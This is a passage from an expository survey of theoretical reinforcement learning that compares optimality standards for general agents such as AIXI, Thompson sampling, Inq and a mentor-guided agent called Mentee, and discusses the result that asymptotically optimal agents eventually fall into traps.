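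Avoiding the search through possible futures saves computation. Kim and Lee compared a computable version of AIQI with the AIXI approximation of Veness and colleagues, using the same prediction method for both, on biased rock-paper-scissors, a simple form of poker and a 4×4 grid. Over 8 runs of each task, AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time. It chose actions much faster, so its runs could last 100,000 steps, against 10,000 for the AIXI approximation. The AIXI approximation can reach optimal performance on these tasks, but it needs orders of magnitude more computation.

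## Whether asymptotic optimality is worth having

An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. If a robot wrecks its own motors and can never earn another reward, the best value still available to it and its own value are both 0, so it counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter doubt that even weak asymptotic optimality is a good standard, because an agent can meet it by steering into traps like this.

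### Counting losses from the start

One could instead count losses from the first step, as Leike does with regret, the shortfall in total undiscounted reward compared with the best policy. Regret over m steps is sublinear if regret per step tends to 0 as m grows.

No policy has sublinear regret in every computable environment. Hutter's example of two environments with opposite traps at the first step proves this. In each environment, one action leads to heaven, a reward of 1 forever, and the other leads to hell, a reward of 0 forever, but the two actions are swapped between the environments. Over m steps, any policy's regrets in the two environments add up to m, so at least one is m/2 or more.

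A standard that counts early losses is too strict for any agent to meet in general, but an agent can meet a standard that ignores them even after early mistakes have permanently ruined its prospects for reward.

### A lever that works only once

Asymptotic optimality can also force an agent into a trap. Suppose the left lever gives 1/2 until the agent first pulls the right lever. From then on, the agent gets 1 at every step in the lucky environment and 0 in the deadly one. The two environments look the same until that first pull.

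An agent that never pulls the right lever has a permanent gap of 1/2 in the lucky environment, while an agent that pulls it has a gap of 0 in both environments from the next step on. To be strongly asymptotically optimal in both, an agent therefore has to pull the right lever eventually, even if it gives the lucky environment only one chance in a million.

Leike's general conclusion, in wording Toby Ord suggested, is that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

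### Why the agent tries everything

Cohen and colleagues turned this into a theorem about all environments with computable probabilities. It uses three definitions:

- A context is a set of finite histories, such as all those in which a robot has just entered its workshop. A program must be able to recognise it.
- An event is a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the robot at some point cuts its own power cable.
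- An event is accessible infinitely often if some context keeps recurring from which a computable policy, followed for k steps, would bring the event about with a probability above some fixed ε. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible.

The theorem also requires the No Heaven Assumption, that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as such rewards don't fill nearly all of its effective horizon.

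Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible.

The main step of the proof is a lemma showing that the agent tries everything. Suppose the robot keeps returning to the workshop, and its value in the true environment μ never exceeds 0.8. In three steps it could pick up a saw, walk to the cable and start cutting. Suppose it completes this sequence only five times.

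1. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like μ until the robot completes the sequence a sixth time, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. A program can compute the sequence and count the completions, so if μ is computable, ν is too.
2. The robot never completes the sequence a sixth time, so it behaves in ν as it does in μ.
3. Whenever the robot stands at the cable with the saw, one more step would give it a value of 1 in ν. Its actual value is at most 0.8, so the gap is at least 0.2. A strongly optimal agent can let this happen only finitely often, so at some point the robot must stop carrying the saw to the cable.
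4. The same argument now applies to the first two steps, with an environment that pays for completing those once more, and then to the first step alone. So the robot must eventually stop picking up the saw. But it enters the workshop infinitely often, and each time it is one step away from a reward that some computable environment would give for picking up the saw. This contradicts strong optimality.

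So the robot repeats the full sequence for as long as it can. If the saw slips nine times out of ten, the cable has about a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 attempts and a 0% chance of surviving forever.

A strongly optimal agent must succeed in every computable environment, including those it gives little weight. This requirement applies to ν even if the robot finds ν implausible.

The other possibility is that destruction becomes inaccessible, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but a robot that could never again do anything with even a small chance of destroying it would have no access to tools, heights or electricity. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem holds for any event. It could mean a reward of 0 forever, or percepts that no longer depend on the agent's actions.

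For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only events whose opportunities take up a positive share of the agent's time. If the robot enters the workshop only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it can leave the cable alone and still be weakly optimal.

Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even if the No Heaven Assumption fails. Kim and Lee's agent does too, because it never stops acting at random. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests adding exploration such as Thompson sampling to AIXI to alleviate its failure to be asymptotically optimal, but this brings the danger of trying everything.

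The theorem gives no bound on when the destruction happens, and it may be extremely far in the future. But the good performance that asymptotic optimality guarantees also has no time bound and may be extremely far off, so the possible delay is little reason to favour the standard.

A better objection is that the proof relies on environments that suddenly change their rules, such as one where the sixth attempt on the cable leads to heaven. An agent that could rule out such changes would not have to keep testing for them. But it would still have to choose between staying ignorant and risking ruin in the lucky and deadly environments, whose rules never change. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough up. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

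### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, perhaps a human, who can choose actions on its behalf. Mentee keeps one set of weights over environments and another over the policies the mentor might be following. At each step it estimates, for every m, how much it would learn if the mentor took over for the next m steps. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The formula for the probability of handing over is almost the same as Inq's exploration formula, with the mentor's actions in place of the agent's own expeditions.

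If the effective horizon is bounded, both priors have finite entropy, and the mentor's true policy is among those that Mentee considers, then with probability 1:

- the probability of handing over tends to 0;
- Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the value of letting the mentor take over for good.

The first result holds because there is only a finite amount to learn. Once little is left to learn, Mentee accurately predicts the results of the mentor's policy and, by on-policy convergence, of its own. If the mentor's policy were worth 0.6 and its own 0.5, Mentee would predict the difference and switch to the mentor's policy.

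This guarantee also compares Mentee only with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's present history. If Mentee has already fallen into a trap, the mentor would do no better, so Mentee would still meet the standard. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, since Mentee may still generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward.

Mentee was tested on a 10×10 grid with dispensers, where each tile had a trap with probability 0.2. A trap gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, all three of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The experiment did not include a plain Bayes-optimal agent, so we can't tell how much of the advantage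 came from the mentor and how much from not exploring recklessly.

Cohen and colleagues know of no stronger guarantee that an agent could have in all computable environments without being doomed. Stronger guarantees are possible in finite Markov decision processes. They cite a result by Vanessa Kosoy for an agent that takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. The agent's total regret stays finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action.

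*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a pessimistic version of AIXI that never starts exploring on its own. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar situations in which it cannot rule out low rewards. It hands control to a mentor at random times and whenever it loses confidence that it can earn rewards near the top of the range.

### When mistakes can be repaired

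Leike argues that asymptotic optimality is the only objective, achievable and nontrivial standard for general environments. Unlike Bayes-optimality and Legg–Hutter intelligence, it does not depend on a prior, and unlike Pareto optimality, it excludes some policies. Where mistakes can be repaired, it also limits regret from the first step.

Leike calls an environment μ recoverable if, as t grows,

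the largest difference, over all policies π, between E[V∗(μ, h) after following the optimal policy] and E[V∗(μ, h) after following π] → 0,

where h is the history before step t. In other words, an agent that has behaved as badly as possible until step t and then switches to the optimal policy can expect almost the same value as one that has behaved optimally all along. In the heaven-and-hell pair this difference is 1 at every step after the first.

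Leike proves that an agent has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment if it is asymptotically optimal in mean there and the discount weights are all positive, never increase, and give an effective horizon that grows more slowly than time.

1. By asymptotic optimality, the agent's expected value approaches the best value available from its own histories.
2. By recoverability, that is nearly as high as the best value available from the rival's histories. So from some step t₀ on, the rival's expected value exceeds the agent's by less than ε.
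3. Under the three conditions, the rival's lead in total reward over m steps is then at most

t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) × Hₘ(ε).

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and t₀ = 1,000, the bound for a million steps is 1,000 + 9,990 + 468, or about 0.0115 per step. As m grows, the first and last terms become negligible and the bound per step approaches ε, which we can make as small as we like.

The theorem can fail if any one of its conditions is dropped. An agent does not care about rewards at steps with zero weight, and it may accept large losses at steps weighted much less than their neighbours. If its horizon grows in proportion to its age, it may spend a fixed share of its life exploring.

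Geometric discounting meets all three conditions, but it makes recoverability very hard to achieve. A mistake that takes a fixed number of steps to repair, like entering the room without reward that takes 10 steps to leave, always uses up the same share of the remaining discount weight. Repairs would therefore have to get faster over time, and with γ = 0.99 even a single lost step would always use up 1% of the weight. Bandits are an exception because a pull has no lasting effects.

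With subgeometric discounting, the share of the remaining discount weight that a repair of fixed length takes up tends to 0. Leike notes that if the horizon grows without limit, every finite-state environment in which the agent can always get from any state to any other is recoverable, even if the agent can't observe the state directly. For the regret theorem to apply to such environments in general, the horizon must therefore grow without limit, but more slowly than time. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean with this kind of discounting, so it has sublinear regret in these environments. Inq's guarantee of strong asymptotic optimality does not apply here, because it requires a bounded horizon.

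If an environment is not recoverable, even an agent that knows it perfectly can have linear regret. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can choose between a reward of 1/2 at every step forever and a reward of 1 for seven steps followed by 0 forever. The second option has a normalized discounted value of 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52, compared with 0.5 for the first, so the agent takes it. After 1,000 steps it has collected 7 instead of 500. This loss comes from discounting rather than from a failure to learn.

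Sublinear regret does not imply strong asymptotic optimality either. In the barren environment, the agent that pulled the right lever only at steps that are powers of two loses 10 units of reward in a million steps, but its gap does not tend to 0.

Others can sometimes make an agent's environment recoverable. Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood, when parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe to explore: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." Meanwhile, the child should learn enough to judge later which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

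### Declining the gamble

A Bayes-optimal agent pulls the single-use lever if that raises its expected reward. Pulling it is worth w(lucky), the weight of the lucky environment, and staying on the left is worth 1/2, so the agent pulls only if w(lucky) is more than 1/2. If w(lucky) is one in a million, pulling would reduce its expected value from 0.5 to 0.000001. Every strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually pulls the lever even then. Patience does not change the Bayes-optimal agent's choice, since a failed pull loses all future reward at any discount factor.

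In *Why AIXI is not asymptotically optimal*, the agent stops trying a lever that might open later. That choice is also right by the agent's own weights, even though each try risks only one step's reward. The case for stopping is much stronger when the possible loss is permanent.

AIXI declines to explore when it judges exploration too risky. Cole Wyeth's *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* (2025) defends this as reasonable and the best one can expect from a general agent. Wyeth also argues that if the agent has false beliefs, people can correct them by giving it a suitable history to learn from, instead of leaving it to find out for itself what its actions do.

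A history in which another agent pulls the right lever and survives would settle the question, but that agent would have had to take the risk. Wyeth's remedy is therefore close to Cohen and colleagues' use of a mentor. It also shares a weakness with forced training, because for any fixed amount of data, some priors are dogmatic enough to withstand it.

Much exploration doesn't pose this dilemma. A chemist may not know what colour a mixture will turn but still be confident that it won't explode. A Bayes-optimal agent can explore in the same way if its weights accurately reflect which experiments are harmless.

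Suppose the agent's prior gives the lucky environment a weight of 0.6. Pulling the lever is then worth 0.6, so the agent pulls it at once, and if the environment is deadly, the agent never earns anything again. It is still Bayes-optimal. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* makes the same point about AIXI, which may avoid traps or enter them depending on its prior. No policy does better on average under the agent's prior, but that average is only as good as the prior's weights, and with a suitable universal prior almost any computable policy comes close to the maximum.

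Wyeth has moved some way towards this view. Wyeth first published the essay in January 2025 as *Rebuttals for ~all criticisms of AIXI*, and later called that title a drastic overstatement. In the revised version, Wyeth accepts as plausible Paul Christiano's argument that simulated civilisations could manipulate predictions based on the universal prior. Wyeth regards the argument as a needlessly complicated example of how bad priors can prevent exploration.

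Genewein and colleagues call AIXI optimal in this average sense, but concede that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that must be useful in our world. Restricting the class of worlds would require further strong assumptions. They suggest that the practical remedy may be to train a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible, which amounts to learning a better prior.

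An agent can also avoid assigning the danger a probability. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests this in a two-armed bandit that may contain a trap. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky, which is correct in some runs and badly wrong in others. The infra-Bayesian agent has no such probability and judges each action by the worse of its expected results in the safe and risky worlds. Under this rule, a pull of the lever that works only once is worth 0, so the agent never pulls it. A wrong probability therefore cannot lead it into the trap, but it also never finds the lucky environment, even if that is almost certainly the true one.

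The table compares the standards, for the class of all computable environments unless it states otherwise.

| Standard | What it requires | Who meets it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | The highest possible value from the start | Only an agent that already knows the environment | Leaves nothing to learn |
| Pareto optimality | No rival does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy | Excludes nothing |
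| Bayes-optimality, or maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence | The highest average value under a prior | AIXI, under its own prior | Only as good as the prior |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap tends to 0 with probability 1 | Inq, with a bounded horizon | The agent has to try everything, including what destroys it |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | The expected gap tends to 0 | Thompson sampling | Ignores early losses; allows long mistakes if they become rare |
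| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average gap tends to 0 | BayesExp, if the horizon grows more slowly than time | The agent has to try everything it regularly has the chance to do |
| Sublinear regret | Loss per step, counted from the start, tends to 0 | No agent in general; Thompson sampling in recoverable environments, with suitable discounting | Traps make it impossible |
| Matching a mentor | Value eventually at least as high as if the mentor took over | Mentee, with a bounded horizon | Needs a trustworthy mentor; only the exploration is safe |

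The asymptotic standards also place no limit on how long an agent may take to improve, even though discounting gives near-term rewards the most weight. Leike would prefer guarantees for finite times, such as explicit bounds on regret, but no agent can meet them in all computable environments without further assumptions.
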